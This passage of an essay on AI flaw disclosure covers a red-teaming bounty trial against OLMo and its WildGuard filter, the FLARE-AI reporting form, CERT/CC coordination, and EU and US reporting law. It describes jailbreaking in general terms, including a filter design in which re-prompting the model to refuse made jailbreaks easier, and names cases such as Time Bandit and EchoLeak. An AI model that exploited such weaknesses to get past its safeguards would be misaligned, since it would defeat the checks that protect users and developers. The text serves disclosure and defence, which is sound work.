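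The trial used OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a separate model that filtered harmful requests and answers. The organisers wrote a document describing the system's purpose and performance, deliberately made its claims too ambitious, and challenged people to prove them wrong. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024).

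Judges from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, asked whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the document. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Volunteers helped participants discuss rejected reports with the judges.

The judges returned most reports at the first stage of review. Typically, a participant had made the model misbehave once, in a way the developers already knew was possible. One failure would often be enough to prove a conventional vulnerability, but a language model's answers vary. If a developer stated that a filter missed 5% of harmful requests, a single miss would be no surprise. The judges wanted evidence that the system failed systematically.

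Many participants found this frustrating, so the organisers began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then produced large numbers of one-off jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them.

One security engineer went through all of these changes. He started with single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the judges rejected them. After several conversations with them, he learned to show general failures and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

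A policy researcher noticed that the document seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice. The model readily gave such advice, and some of it was false. In response, the organisers changed the document to exclude legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues argue that this change substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat two earlier incidents in which lawyers cited invented cases in court filings. This seems optimistic, because the lawyers had used ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and few people read a model's documentation before asking it a question. The change is more useful to a company deciding whether to build a legal product on OLMo.

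The judges also found a problem in how the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal and made jailbreaks easier. A person testing only OLMo or only WildGuard would have missed this problem, and in a commercial product each model could come from a different company. McGregor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers document the whole system, not just the model.

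The trial shows that people with no experience of this kind of report can learn to write good ones, but they needed a lot of personal help. The judges ran what amounted to a help desk and called in legal and other specialists when needed. An online programme with thousands of reporters could not easily offer the same help. Many of the judges worked for the organisation that made the model, so the trial did not test independent judging, although Longpre and colleagues later described the panel as independent.

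### From a common form to FLARE-AI

Longpre, McIlvenny and others wrote a 2025 paper that came out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI. They wanted researchers to use a standard report, developers to run disclosure programmes for all kinds of flaws, and a shared centre to coordinate reports that concern several companies.

Each proposal deals with a different obstacle. A standard report saves researchers from describing the same flaw in a dozen formats, but it doesn't help if the developer's programme excludes that flaw. A broader programme would solve that problem, but only for the developer that runs it. A shared centre could then tell other developers about the flaw.

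FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) mainly provides the standard report and a way to distribute it. Longpre and colleagues based its design partly on their survey of 12 reporting systems. Of the 12, eight coordinated with other organisations, nine offered some route to public disclosure, and only three allowed anonymous reports (Anthropic's form, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's).

Of the forms, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked whether a researcher had published a flaw or was about to. Companies and coordinators said they needed to know this because it affects how urgently they must act.

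Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Researchers who report flaws wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. The team compromised by requiring only about six fields and offering up to 30.

A report goes through four main stages:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because even possessing it can be illegal.
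2. The other answers determine which questions appear next. The reporter identifies the model or product, describes the flaw and can add evidence and plans for publication.
3. The software creates a file that other organisations' computers can read and sort automatically. The reporter can download it without giving a name or leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.
4. The software suggests developers, coordinators and public databases that should receive the report, based on what the reporter has entered. The reporter chooses among them and sends it once.

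CERT/CC has connected FLARE-AI to VINCE. Its experts will review the reports they receive this way and contact the affected companies if they think it necessary. McIlvenny says they can also check for the same flaw on other platforms, publish notes and issue CVEs. Time Bandit had already gone through VINCE, so Carnegie Mellon overstated the novelty when it announced that the AI community had no formal pathway until now.

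The expert review matters because the software can use only the information it has. A researcher who has tested a jailbreak on one chatbot may name only that chatbot, so the automatic suggestions could leave out other companies with the same problem, and somebody still has to test those companies' models.

Nobody has shown that FLARE-AI leads to faster repairs. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the team clarified confusing terms and added missing options. These trials tested whether people could use the form, not what companies did with the reports. Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on the number of reports, triage speed and coordination quality for future research.

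According to Zhu and colleagues, the launch version was a demonstration that delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it could produce a file and a list of recipients, but the researcher had to send the report.

Wider use could also create problems. One click could send a bad report to a dozen companies' triage teams, many of which already have too many AI-written submissions. A researcher who wants a bounty may have to avoid the tool because of confidentiality rules such as Anthropic's. Longpre and colleagues also warn that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store them centrally.

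### What the law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to the authorities. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the vulnerability and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available, according to the European Commission's page on the act. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month.

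The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and to a national security response team, which normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. FLARE-AI's creators want similar automatic distribution for AI flaws, but the EU system is backed by a legal duty.

However, ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) limits this duty to vulnerabilities that a malicious actor is known to be exploiting, and to severe incidents. A researcher's demonstration does not meet that test. EchoLeak, which Microsoft said nobody had used against its customers, would probably not have required a report even if the rules had applied in 2025. But a researcher who showed a company that criminals were already using a flaw might trigger the 24-hour deadline, so companies have good reason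 to read the reports they receive.

The Act applies to "products with digital elements". The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives apps and computer programmes as examples and says the duty includes products already on the market. A code editor that people install clearly fits this description, but it is less clear how the Act treats a chatbot that people use only through a website.

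Reporting to the authorities doesn't necessarily inform the public either. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says manufacturers have to tell affected users according to the risk, but don't have to make a public announcement.

The Act's main obligations, which start on 11 December 2027, may help outside researchers more. Manufacturers will need a process for coordinated disclosure, which many AI companies lack. Article 13 also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and to address it in its own product. That could reduce disputes like the one over Windsurf and Anthropic's software kit. The rule would be most useful for AI if it covered models that products reach over the internet, but it isn't clear that such models count as components.

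Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, so it generally applies after harm has occurred, not when somebody discovers a flaw. High-risk uses include biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, and an ordinary chatbot does not obviously belong in any of these categories.

A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as regulated machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect on these systems before those dates. The EU's AI Office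 will receive serious incident reports for some AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The United States has relied more on voluntary cooperation. In January 2025, CISA released a guide with checklists for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and new vulnerabilities in them. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, told Axios that no single organisation had all the information needed to manage the risks of AI (*Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*, 2025).

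In 2026, the White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle as a way to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities that AI discovers. A vulnerability in an AI company's software might therefore qualify if an AI found it, but a jailbreak that a person found would not obviously fit.

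### Failures that would remain

A shared reporting tool would help most when a researcher can't find the right address. With one, Benjamin Flesch might not have needed to try nine channels to report the flaw in ChatGPT's crawler. PromptArmor could have sent its report on OpenAI's log viewer to CERT/CC as well as Bugcrowd, so that one contractor's mistake would not have ended the matter.

The tool would help Johann Rehberger much less, because his reports often reached the right company and then went unanswered. CERT/CC could ask again and eventually publish a note, but he was already publishing the flaws himself. The EU's 24-hour deadline would have applied only if attackers were using the flaws, and it would have required the company to notify the authorities, not to answer him.

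Disagreements over scope would also continue, because better delivery of reports can't resolve them. DeepSeek read CERT/CC's report and replied, but did not accept that it described a vulnerability. Article 73 will rarely apply to a jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone.

A coordinator also cannot see a company's logs. CERT/CC could press a company to check whether an apparent leak was real, but it would have to rely on the company's answer.

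Coordinators could do more to check fixes. CERT/CC had reproduced Time Bandit, so it could have tested variations before describing the problem as mitigated, and tested again a few months later. This testing would take staff time for every model and every update, and neither FLARE-AI nor the EU's reporting deadlines provide staff for it.
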